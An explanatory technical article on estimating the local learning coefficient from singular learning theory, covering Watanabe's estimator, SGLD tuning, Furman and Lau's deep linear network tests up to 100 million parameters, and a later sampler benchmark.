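# Furman and Lau's test of local learning coefficient estimates in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters

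## What the local learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how degenerate a trained neural network's solution is, meaning how freely the network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can change without making its predictions much worse. A low LLC means that many nearby parameter settings do almost as well, and in that sense the solution is simple. The concept comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. AI safety researchers estimate the LLC repeatedly during training because a jump in the estimate can mark the moment when a network acquires new internal structure (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

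Nobody can calculate the LLC of a practical network exactly, so using it in practice depends on accurate estimates. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) test a sampling method that needs little computation, using deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. A deep linear network is a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, so it multiplies its input by the product of those matrices.

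### Volume scaling

Write w for the full list of a network's d parameters, and L(w) for the population loss, the average error over the whole distribution that the data come from. Let w* be a local minimum of L, and fix a small region around it that contains no point of lower loss. Now allow a tolerance ε and collect every w in the region whose loss exceeds L(w*) by at most ε. The volume of that set, V(ε), shrinks as ε goes to zero, and for the smooth losses that the theory covers it shrinks like a power:

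V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant and m is a whole number. In simple cases m is usually 1, and the logarithmic factor disappears. The exponent λ, also written λ(w*), is the LLC. If we ignore the logarithmic factor, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ.

For the two-parameter loss L = w₁² + w₂², the points where the loss is at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. The disc's area is πε, which is proportional to ε to the first power, so the exponent λ is 1.

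For L = w₁²w₂⁴ on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the loss is zero along both axes. The points within the tolerance ε form a cross that thins as ε falls, with area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 10,000, but the cross's area by a factor of only about 10.

The cross also shows why the coefficient is local. The loss is zero everywhere on the cross, but the LLC varies. It is 1/4 at the origin and at every other point with w₂ = 0. Near any other point on the cross, such as w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5, the factor w₂⁴ is roughly constant, so the loss is roughly proportional to w₁² and the LLC is 1/2. The global learning coefficient is the smallest LLC among all global minima of the population loss, which is 1/4 here.

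### Why networks fall below d/2

Classical statistics deals with regular models, in which different parameters always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction from its one optimum. The set of parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum is then an ellipsoid with a radius of order √ε in each of d directions, so its volume is of order ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that curvature affects only the constant multiplying ε^(d/2), not the exponent, which is why the LLC differs from older measures of how "flat" or "broad" a minimum is.

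Neural networks break both conditions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so the optimal settings form a curve or a higher-dimensional surface along which the loss is constant. Some of this freedom is the same everywhere. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero), doubling the weights and biases going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the output unchanged. The freedom that varies from solution to solution is more interesting. For example, Levine points out that if a column of one weight matrix is zero, one can change the corresponding row of the matrix before it without affecting the output.

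Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gave a rule of thumb in an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of eight squares in a space of ten parameters, the LLC is 8/2 = 4, where a regular model would have 10/2 = 5. Twice the LLC thus works as an effective number of parameters. But it is not a literal count of the directions that matter, because higher powers are flatter than squares and lower the LLC further. For example, the LLC for w₁²w₂⁴ is 1/4.

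### What the coefficient predicts

A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameters, and reweights it by how well each parameter fits the n data points seen so far. The result is the posterior. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over its prior, assigned to those data, so a low value means that the model predicted them well. Watanabe proved that for large n

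F = n · Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n + smaller terms

where Lₙ is the average loss on the n data points, w₀ is an optimal parameter and λ is the global coefficient. In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, the familiar penalty for having more parameters. In a singular model λ takes the place of d/2.

The same expansion holds for each region with the local coefficient, and it describes a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity. Suppose one region has an LLC lower by 2 and another has a loss lower by 0.01. With 100 data points, the simpler region has an advantage of 2 log 100, about 9.2, from its lower LLC and a disadvantage of only 1 from its higher loss, so it holds most of the posterior. With 10,000 data points, the advantage is 18.4 and the disadvantage is 100, so the more accurate region holds most of the posterior. Murfet warned on AXRP that the smaller terms could in principle spoil such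 predictions in real systems, so the predictions have to be checked empirically.

The coefficient also affects how well a model generalizes. If the model can represent the truth exactly and one predicts by averaging over the posterior, the expected gap between prediction and truth (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) is λ/n plus terms that vanish faster than 1/n. In practice, engineers do not compute this average. They train one network by stochastic gradient descent, which takes small downhill steps on random batches of data, and no theorem yet extends the result to that network's test error.

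The LLC measures how easily a particular model can implement a function, so a function with a lower LLC is simpler only relative to that model. Furman and Lau illustrate this with a one-parameter model, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/16 when the model implements the lookup table and 1/2 when it implements the identity. The LLC therefore ranks the lookup table as simpler, because the model was designed to make it easier to implement.

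### Watanabe's estimator

The definition requires the population loss and a volume in d dimensions, neither of which is available for a real network. Sampling gets around both. Suppose that one draws parameters near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), where β, the inverse temperature, sets how heavily the loss counts. Since the volume within tolerance grows like the λ-th power of the tolerance, the excess loss K = L(w) − L(w*) of a random draw has a density proportional to K^(λ−1) · exp(−nβK). This is a gamma distribution, and its mean is λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore returns λ. With the loss on the data in place of the population loss, the estimator is

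λ̂(w*) = nβ · (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

For example, suppose there are a million data points and β = 1/log n, so nβ is about 72,400. If the average loss of the sampled parameters is 0.001 above the loss at w*, the estimate is about 72.

The choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe (2013), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. At β = 1 the samples sit so close to the minimum that their excess loss, of order λ/n, is no larger than the random differences between the loss on n data points and the population loss. Lowering β to 1/log n spreads the samples out until the shape of the population loss dominates. Watanabe's aim was to estimate the free energy without knowing the true distribution, and the theorem also gives the error of the coefficient. With exact sampling at this temperature,

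λ̂ = λ + U · √(λ / (2 log n)) + terms of order 1/log n

where U is a random quantity that depends on the data and stays bounded in size as n grows. Convergence is slow. Going from a million data points to a trillion only doubles log n, and so shrinks the random term by a factor of about 1.4. On the other hand the term grows only like the square root of λ. At a million data points it is about 0.19 · U relative to a coefficient of 1, but 0.0019 · U relative to a coefficient of 10,000. For large networks, then, this source of error is a minor worry next to the sampling itself.

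### Three changes for large networks

Watanabe's theorem assumes exact averages over the posterior of the whole model. Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, changed the method so that it would run on a neural network, but each change had a drawback.

An average over all of parameter space would reflect the global coefficient. To keep the sampler near w\*, Lau, Murfet and Wei multiplied the sampled distribution by exp(−γ‖w − w\*‖²/2), which acts like a spring whose strength is γ. The theorem covers a bounded region with a sharp boundary, and Hitchcock and Hoogland, who use the same spring, acknowledge that it falls outside the theorem because it has no such boundary. The spring can also bias the estimate. In a direction where the loss is aw², the correct contribution to λ is 1/2, but the spring lowers it to ½ · 2nβa/(2nβa +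 γ). This is a serious underestimate unless γ is small compared with 2nβa. If the spring is too weak, though, the sampler can drift to a different minimum.

Computing the exact gradient of Lₙ requires a pass over all n data points at every step. The modified method uses a random minibatch of m points instead, as ordinary training does. The minibatch gradient equals the exact gradient on average, but it adds its own noise, so the method no longer samples exactly from the intended distribution.

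**SGLD in place of exact sampling.** Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) draws approximate samples by taking small gradient steps and adding Gaussian noise. With ε now standing for the step size, one update is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) · [nβ∇Lₘ(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √ε · ηₜ

where Lₘ is the loss on the current batch and ηₜ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient term moves the parameters downhill, the spring term moves them back toward w*, and the noise pushes them out again. A run starts at w* and records the batch loss at each step. One discards the early part of the run (the burn-in), in which the loss is still climbing, averages the rest, subtracts the loss at w* and multiplies by nβ.

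Exact Langevin methods accept or reject each move, which removes the error due to finite step size. With minibatches, this step takes a lot of computation or is ineffective, so SGLD omits it and is at best approximately correct when the step size ε is small. Even this approximate correctness is unproven for deep linear networks, because they violate the conditions that the usual convergence theorems assume.

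### The question open in early 2024

The theorem behind the estimator therefore did not fully cover the version that was practical to run, which departed from it at three points. The evidence was also thin. Lau, Murfet and Wei had recovered true values only in toy models with two parameters. At about 2 million parameters, they had shown that repeated runs gave similar answers, but a sampler with a consistent bias would also give similar answers every time. Furman and Lau noted that the 2023 work had presented its number as a complexity measure inspired by the learning coefficient, not as an accurate measurement of it. Other researchers were already using it to study how structure develops in networks, including transformers, the architecture behind language models.

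Murfet told AXRP that he had been "extremely pessimistic" about estimating the coefficient in models of a hundred million parameters. He thinks accurately sampling a large network's posterior will probably never be possible. The hope was that the LLC depends only on some robust feature of the posterior that even a crude sampler can capture. Testing this required large models with known coefficients, but few existed because calculating the coefficient exactly takes serious algebraic geometry for each type of model. Miki Aoyagi's exact values for deep linear networks provided such models.

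Furman and Lau posted their preprint, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, on 6 February 2024. Lau withdrew it on 30 September, and its listing now includes neither a PDF nor a reason for the withdrawal. The experiments on deep linear networks reappeared in a longer paper by Lau, Furman, George Wang, Murfet and Susan Wei, *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2025), at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics.

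## Comparing the estimates with exact values in deep linear networks

Furman and Lau took their exact values from Aoyagi's 2024 formula for the global learning coefficient of any deep linear network. The optimal parameters of such a network form a large set, parts of which can cross each other.

### Aoyagi's formula

A network of N weight matrices has layer widths H₀ (the input), H₁, …, H_N (the output). If the function to be learned is a matrix of rank r, meaning that its outputs span r dimensions, then the width of layer i exceeds this rank by Δᵢ = Hᵢ − r.

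Very wide layers drop out of the formula. To find the layers that count, sort all of them by width, including the input and output, and take the two narrowest. Let ℓ be the number of layers taken minus one, and s the sum of their Δ values. Add the next layer if its Δ is at most s/ℓ, update ℓ and s, and continue until a layer fails this condition. Finally, let p be the sum of the products ΔᵢΔⱼ over all pairs of chosen layers. Then

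λ = r(H₀ + H_N − r)/2 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ) − (ℓ − 1)s²/(4ℓ) + p/2

where a = s − ℓ(⌈s/ℓ⌉ − 1) and ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. So a is the remainder when s is divided by ℓ, except that a = ℓ when the division is exact, and the term containing it is then zero. Furman and Lau print the formula without defining a. Hitchcock and Hoogland supply the definition, although in the rule for choosing layers they print "max" in one place where the earlier paper correctly has "min".

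For example, take three layers of width 3 and an end-to-end rank of 1. The network has two 3×3 matrices, so 18 parameters, and a regular model of that size would have a coefficient of 9. Every Δ is 2. All three layers count, because the third has Δ = 2 and s/ℓ is 4 when its turn comes. That gives ℓ = 2, s = 6, p = 12 and a = 2, so

λ = 2.5 + 0 − 4.5 + 6 = 4

Adding a third 3×3 matrix raises the regular value to 13.5 but leaves λ at 4. When Furman and Lau evaluated the formula for random networks with 2 to 800 layers and widths of 100 to 2,000, λ fell as the networks got deeper, even though the number of parameters rose.

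In *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) found a simpler meaning for the formula. The coefficient is half the codimension of the set of optimal parameters, where the codimension is the dimension of the whole parameter space minus the dimension of the set. In the example, the parameter space has 18 dimensions and the set has three pieces, with 9, 9 and 10 dimensions. The largest piece determines the set's dimension, so the codimension is 18 − 10 = 8 and the coefficient is 4. In other models, half the codimension is only an upper limit on the coefficient. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, for example, half the codimension is 1/2, but the coefficient is 1/4.

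### The procedure

For each test, Furman and Lau chose a network's depth and layer widths at random and drew each entry of its weight matrices from a standard normal distribution to get the true parameter w*. They drew each input coordinate uniformly between −10 and 10 and used the network's outputs as labels, without adding noise. The loss at w* is therefore zero, so w* is a global minimum.

Random Gaussian matrices have full rank, so Furman and Lau also lowered some of the ranks. They write that "with probability 0.5" each matrix received a random rank between zero and its maximum. It is unclear whether they made this random choice once per network or separately for each matrix. A single choice per network would have left every matrix at full rank in about half of the networks, while separate choices would have done so in only about one in a thousand networks of ten matrices.

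Every run used γ = 1, a batch size of 500 and β = 1/log n, and kept only the last 10% of the chain. The other settings depended on the size of the network:

| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Weight matrices | Layer widths | Step size ε | Chain length | Data points n | Runs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
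| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

Furman and Lau tuned the sampler once for each size class rather than for each network. In the four larger classes, each batch holds 1/2,000 of the data, so a step needs roughly 1/2,000 of the computation of a full-gradient step. Full-gradient sampling would have been too slow for the largest networks.

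The noiseless labels make this test easier than an ordinary training problem. Because the network fits every data point exactly at w*, the gradient there is zero on every minibatch, not just on average. SGLD does not correct for minibatch noise, but here that noise fades as the sampler approaches the minimum, which would not happen with noisy labels. Lau and colleagues note that using noiseless labels amounts to assuming a very small noise variance.

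### Accuracy up to 100 million parameters

The estimates follow the exact values closely in all six size classes. On Furman and Lau's log-log plot, the points lie near the line where the two are equal.

In practice nobody knows the true parameter, so Furman and Lau ran a second version of the test. They trained each network by stochastic gradient descent for 50,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, and estimated the coefficient where training ended. The estimates again followed the exact values. This version uses the same data to find the minimum and to measure the loss around it, but Lau and colleagues saw no harm from that.

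Half the parameter count would have been a far less accurate estimate of λ. In a deep linear network, λ is at most half the number of entries in the end-to-end matrix. With widths of up to 3,000, that is at most 4.5 million, whereas half of 100 million parameters is 50 million. The sampler gave values of the right size without any information about which parameters were redundant.

Readers can judge the accuracy of the estimates only by eye, because Furman and Lau plot their results but give no averages or spreads as numbers. The exact values range over several orders of magnitude, mostly because the layer widths do, so an error of 10% is hard to see on logarithmic axes. Furman and Lau also plot the results on linear axes and plot the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, for each size class.

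Some runs are also missing, either because computing power was limited or because chains diverged, meaning that their values grew until they were useless. The largest class has only 54 runs, and Furman and Lau do not say how many of its missing runs diverged. If chains diverge more often near steep minima, the remaining runs are not a fair sample of the networks drawn.

### Global and local values

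As Furman and Lau noted, Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the global minima, but their sampler started from a random global minimum, where the LLC may be higher. They expected the two values to be close but were not certain. Hitchcock and Hoogland, whose later benchmark uses exact local values, describe Aoyagi's value as only a lower bound on the correct LLC in Furman and Lau's 2024 test.

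The calculations below use the published formulas to work out the size of the gap in simple cases. Furman and Lau do not report these results.

In the earlier network with widths 3, 3, 3 and end-to-end rank 1, λ = 4, but the LLC at a particular minimum can be higher. One example is the minimum where the first matrix W₁ is the identity and the second matrix W₂ has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so that their product has rank 1. Because W₁ is invertible, small changes to W₂ alone can change all nine entries of the product independently. The population loss is a constant times the sum of the squares of those nine changes, so in suitable coordinates it is a sum of nine squares, and the LLC is 9/2 = 4.5. A perfect estimator would return 4.5 here, which would look like a 12.5% overestimate when compared with Aoyagi's formula.

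Other minima of the same network have other values. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, give a formula for the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the product. For two 3×3 matrices it is

3 · rank(W₁) + 3 · rank(W₂) − rank(W₁) · rank(W₂)

At a minimum this number is also the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In other words, it counts the directions in which the loss curves upward. Three kinds of minima, all with a product of rank 1, compare as follows:

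| Rank of W₁ | Rank of W₂ | Curved directions | Half that number | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |

Half the number of curved directions equals the LLC in the first two rows. In the last row it gives 2.5, which is 1.5 too low because it leaves out the contribution of fourth-order terms in the loss. These terms don't affect the curvature at the minimum. An estimator that just counted curved directions would therefore be wrong only in the last row.

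The gap between local and global values can be much larger than in this example. Consider a wide network of N square matrices of width H, where one matrix has rank r and the others are invertible. The LLC is H²/2, by the same argument as before, while Aoyagi's formula gives approximately

λ ≈ H²/2 − (N − 1)(H − r)²/(4N)

When only one matrix has reduced rank and r is half of H, the local value is about 7% higher than the global one with two matrices and about 13% higher with ten. If r is zero instead, it is 33% higher with two matrices and about 82% higher with ten. When several matrices have reduced rank, the local value can be closer to the global one, as the table shows.

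No local value is below the global minimum, so correct estimates should lie on or above Aoyagi's values. If a sampler's estimates are somewhat too low, this error can cancel the gap between the local and global values, and the sampler will look more accurate than it is.

The two values coincide when every matrix has full rank, in which case the rank r of the product equals the smallest layer width. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show that the set of optimal parameters is then smooth, with no crossings. Results from Trager and colleagues imply that there are r(H₀ + H_N − r) curved directions, and λ is exactly half that number. These networks are still a demanding test, because the sampler has to detect as many as nine million curved directions among 100 million parameters. But they do not test whether it can handle true singularities, where curvature gives the wrong value of λ. How many of Furman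 and Lau's networks had full rank depends on whether they made the decision to reduce rank separately for each matrix or once for the whole network.

### The estimate during training

Furman and Lau also tracked the estimate during training. They followed a design by Jacot and colleagues, who had studied deep linear networks that start from very small weights. Training in such networks tends to pass near a series of saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but not at a minimum. At each saddle point, the network computes a matrix of higher rank than at the previous one. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau near each saddle point.

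The networks had five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of equal width H. The target was a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the data were 10,000 Gaussian inputs with noiseless labels. The initial weights were Gaussian with variance H^(−1.5), and training used stochastic gradient descent without momentum. At regular intervals, Furman and Lau ran a chain of 100 steps from the current weights, with ε = 10⁻⁶, γ = 1 and a batch size of 128.

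Estimating the local learning coefficient during training required a change to the method, because the estimator has to start at a minimum of the loss and a partly trained network isn't at one. Furman and Lau replaced the labels with the network's own current outputs. The current weights fit these new labels perfectly, so they are a global minimum of the new loss. The estimate then measures how degenerate the current weights are, however well they perform the original task.

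The estimates rose as the loss fell from one plateau to the next. Furman and Lau conclude that the method can quickly detect when training moves to a different saddle. They add that it is unnecessary for this purpose in deep linear networks, since the training loss and the nuclear norm already show these changes. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions.

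However, the formulas also imply that the exact LLC probably did not rise at all. Random initial weights give matrices of full rank, and training will almost never reduce the rank exactly, even if some singular values stay tiny. If the hidden layers are at least five units wide, the product of the network's current weight matrices then has rank 5, and the exact LLC for the relabelled data is 25/2 = 12.5 at every point in training. Using the nearby saddle in place of the current weights gives no rise either if the hidden layers have ten or more units, because Aoyagi's formula then gives 12.5 for every rank from 0 to 5. Only narrower networks would show a rise. With a single hidden layer of width 5, for example, the global coefficient goes from 9.5 at rank 0 to 12.5 at rank 5.

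The number of curved directions does rise with rank. If every matrix has rank r, the formula of Trager and colleagues gives r(10 − r), which is 0, 9, 16, 21, 24 and 25 as r goes from 0 to 5. Estimates from a short chain may well depend on this number. In 100 steps at ε = 10⁻⁶, the added noise moves each weight by only about 0.01 in a flat direction, and over that distance a tiny singular value has almost the same effect on the sampler as zero. The estimates then reflect the shape of the loss at the scale the sampler covers, rather than in the limit of zero tolerance.

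## Tuning the sampler, and a stricter test of it

Comparing estimates with exact values tests the whole method at once. To isolate the effect of minibatches on the estimates, Furman and Lau compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses all the data for each gradient and includes the accept-or-reject step that SGLD omits. The test network had ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. A randomly drawn "true" network of the same shape generated noiseless labels. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵, SGLD used batches of 32, and the number of data points n ranged from 100 to 100,000.

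The two methods gave nearly the same estimate at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. At n = 100,000, a MALA step needs the gradient on more than 3,000 times as many data points as an SGLD step. Nobody knows the exact coefficient of this network, so the agreement shows only that minibatches added little error. The noiseless labels helped keep that error small, as in the deep linear networks. The comparison also can't detect errors that both samplers share, such as error from stopping too early.

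### How the step size causes errors

In Furman and Lau's experience, the step size ε affects accuracy more than any other setting. A one-parameter example shows why. Suppose the loss is aw², and write k = 2nβa for the curvature that the sampler encounters. Without the spring and minibatch noise, the SGLD update is

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − εk/2) · wₜ + √ε · ηₜ

The correct LLC is 1/2. A chain that starts at the minimum gives, on average after t steps,

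½ · [1 − (1 − εk/2)^(2t)] / (1 − εk/4)

The numerator stays below 1 until the chain has spread out, so a short chain or a small step gives an underestimate. The denominator raises the estimate, which is 11% too high at εk = 0.4 and 33% too high at εk = 1 once the chain has spread out. At εk = 4 the chain diverges.

A real network's curvature varies by direction, but plain SGLD uses the same step size ε in all of them. The steepest direction therefore limits ε, and the flattest ones determine how long the chain must be. If εk is 0.4 in the steepest direction, a direction with 10,000 times less curvature needs about 58,000 steps to reach 90% of its contribution.

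### The tuning procedure

Furman and Lau recommend a procedure that needs no exact value:

1. Choose a trial step size and run the sampler.
2. On perhaps one step in twenty, compute the probability that MALA would have accepted the move. Adjust the step size until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95.
3. Lengthen the chain until the recorded loss stops rising.
4. Discard the burn-in and average only the flat part.
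5. Tune again for each new model size.

For a move from w to w′, the acceptance probability is

min(1, π(w′) · q(w | w′) / [π(w) · q(w′ | w)])

where π is the density that the sampler should follow and q(w′ | w) is the density with which it proposes w′ from w. The ratio is close to 1 when steps are small and tends to fall as numerical error grows. SGLD still makes every move, so the number serves only as a warning.

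Low acceptance calls for a smaller step size, because larger steps cause more numerical error, and very high acceptance leaves room for a larger one, which saves computation. Furman and Lau reverse this advice. They tell readers to increase the step when acceptance is below the range, "to avoid numerical error", and to consider decreasing it when acceptance is above the range, to save computation. Lau and colleagues repeat the mistake in the later paper.

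The third step takes time. When the loss rises slowly over a long period, the estimate can still be far too low, because the chain has not finished spreading along the flatter directions.

Even one sampler setting per size class is coarse. In the deep linear network experiments, Furman and Lau found that the average acceptance rate varied widely between networks of similar size and was low in some runs. They warn that estimates from those runs may be poor.

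### Failures and their signs

| Problem | Effect on the estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Step too small, or chain too short | Too low | Lengthen the chain, or raise ε if acceptance allows |
| Step too large | Too high, or the chain diverges | Lower ε and lengthen the chain |
| Sampler finds lower loss than at w* | Too low, possibly negative | Check that w* is near a minimum, then lower ε |
| Spring strength γ too large | Reflects the spring more than the loss | Reduce γ |

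Fixing one of the last two problems can make the other worse, because reducing γ lets the sampler move farther from w*. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping γ between 1 and 10, gradually lowering the step size, and running the chain long enough for the loss to level off.

Negative estimates are most likely when training has not reached a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the case of a loss that simply slopes, with gradient g and no curvature. With exact sampling, the usual estimator then returns

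−(nβ)² · ‖g‖² / γ

With a million data points and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.0001 would give an estimate of about −52 if the slope continued as far as the sampler drifts. Cai uses a different estimator, based on the variance of the sampled loss, which does not need the loss at w*. On the same slope it would give about +52, so a positive estimate does not prove that the sampler started at a minimum. Cai's method also subtracts the noise from evaluating the loss on minibatches, but it does not correct errors in where the sampler goes.

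### A benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland posted their benchmark in July 2025 and have since revised it. The 2024 test compared local estimates with a global value. Their benchmark instead compares local estimates with exact local values, using minima constructed so that those values are known.

The construction relies on Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's classification of the ways matrices can multiply to a given product. Changing the coordinates used at each layer turns one list of matrices into another without changing the LLC. Two lists are related this way exactly when they have the same ranks for every matrix and every product of consecutive matrices. Each architecture has finitely many such rank patterns. For instance, there are only six for two 3×3 matrices whose product has rank 1.

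The set of optimal parameters consists of several pieces, and the rank pattern at a minimum determines which pieces pass through it. The LLC there is half the smallest codimension among those pieces. This explains the values in the earlier 3×3 example, where the pieces have codimensions 9, 8 and 9. Only a piece of codimension 9 passes through the minimum with ranks 3 and 1, so the LLC is 4.5. All three pieces meet where both ranks are 1, so the LLC there is 4.

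Hitchcock and Hoogland use two kinds of minima, always in networks whose layers all have the same width d:

- At *special* parameters, every matrix has the same rank as the end-to-end product. These are the most degenerate minima, and Aoyagi's formula gives their LLC. The networks have up to about 100 million parameters.
- At *generic* parameters, each matrix has a randomly chosen rank, and the minimum is usually less degenerate. A computer has to search for all the pieces that pass through it, and their number grows so fast that the networks stop at about 10,000 parameters.

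In both cases, the procedure starts with matrices of zeros and ones that have the required ranks, then applies random changes of coordinates. These changes stretch or shrink each direction by a factor of at most about 1.65, so the weights stay moderate and the outputs do not grow out of control with depth. Furman and Lau describe weight matrices whose entries have variance 1, which would make each layer of width 1,000 multiply the typical size of the outputs by about 32. At their step sizes, SGLD would diverge immediately in a network of ten such layers, so their deeper networks almost certainly had smaller weights than the paper states.

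The other settings match those of the larger 2024 experiments, but Hitchcock and Hoogland define the task with Gaussian noise in the labels, so minibatch noise no longer vanishes at the minimum.

### Results for five samplers

The benchmark covers plain SGLD and four other samplers. Two of these use preconditioning, which gives each parameter its own step size and a matching amount of noise. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and takes smaller steps where gradients have been large. Adam-like SGLD does the same, but also replaces the current gradient with a running average of gradients. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the parameters momentum and friction, and SGNHT adjusts the friction as it runs.

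| Sampler | Generic minima, up to about 10,000 parameters | Special minima in networks of the same size | Special minima, 100,000 to 100 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | Accurate | Underestimates | Average error near zero only where many runs diverge |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | Overestimates | Mild overestimation | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
| Adam-like SGLD | Overestimates | Mild overestimation | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes |
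| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate on average, more scatter | More sensitive to step size than the preconditioned samplers |

Every sampler's estimates vary more at special minima than at generic ones. Plain SGLD also becomes biased there, and raising its step size mostly makes more runs fail. The one-parameter example suggests that this happens because the loss at a special minimum is flat to second order in many directions and rises only with the fourth or a higher power of the distance. The chain has to travel some way before the loss increases much, and larger steps, which would get it there sooner, cause numerical instability in the steep directions.

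This result makes it less likely that an underestimate hid the gap between local and global values in the 2024 test. Furman and Lau drew their minima at random, so those minima resemble the generic ones, at which plain SGLD is accurate. However, the evidence comes only from small networks.

Preconditioning helps most in large networks. At 10 million parameters, plain SGLD's average error approaches zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverge. The preconditioned samplers are accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates vary less for the same average error. Their advantage is smaller at 100 million parameters and less clear at 100,000. In the smallest networks, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why the preconditioned samplers overestimate at generic minima in small networks, and nobody has tested whether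 they still do in large ones.

Researchers often care less about the coefficient's value than about whether it rises or falls. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore took all pairs of networks in a size class and counted how often the estimates put them in the right order. In the larger classes, the preconditioned samplers ordered pairs correctly over a wider range of step sizes, including some too small to give accurate values. However, layer widths within a class differ by a factor of four to ten, so many pairs have very different coefficients. Detecting a small change during a single training run is harder.

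Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version for practical use because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its loss trace spikes and its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above half the parameter count, the maximum possible LLC. The Adam-like version gets worse gradually, without an obvious sign of failure.

The small-network comparison of generic and special minima somewhat overstates how accurate all five samplers would be in practice, because Hitchcock and Hoogland gave each one the step size with the best average accuracy. Finding that step size requires knowing the exact learning coefficients. Someone measuring an ordinary network would have to choose it from acceptance probabilities and loss traces.

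### Why theory does not settle the matter

Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient of the loss grows no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks violate this assumption. Each entry of the end-to-end matrix is a polynomial of degree N in the weights, where N is the number of matrices, and the loss is quadratic in these entries. With probability one, the loss on the data is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient has degree 2N − 1. The gradient grows linearly only when N = 1, in which case the network has no degenerate minima. A known theorem implies that full-gradient Langevin sampling without an accept-or-reject step diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

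A network with two weights shows how a sampler can diverge in theory and still work in practice. Let the loss be (w₁w₂ − 1)², and suppose both weights have drifted to a large value w. The gradient with respect to each weight is then about 2w³, so one step changes w to about w(1 − εnβw²). If εnβw² is greater than 2, the step overshoots zero and ends farther from zero than w began, and the next step overshoots by more. With a million data points and ε = 10⁻⁷, this happens once w exceeds about 17. The noise would eventually carry the chain that far, but a chain of 50,000 steps that starts near w₁ = w₂ = 1 has almost no chance of getting there.

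A useful theorem would therefore have to describe what a chain of limited length does near its starting point. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that a proof for a bounded region would not be enough, because their sampler has no boundary. They consider it a central question what determines the region that a chain effectively explores. In the largest 2024 experiments, the length of the chain kept the sampler local, and the spring can hardly have done so. At ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps of noise move a parameter by only about 0.03 in a flat direction, whereas a spring with γ = 1 would eventually allow a spread of about 1.

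Even with a perfect sampler, the estimate might not converge to the LLC. Lau and colleagues show that their estimator, with the spring included, recovers a well-defined coefficient as n grows. It is only a conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC, and they leave open what conditions γ must satisfy.

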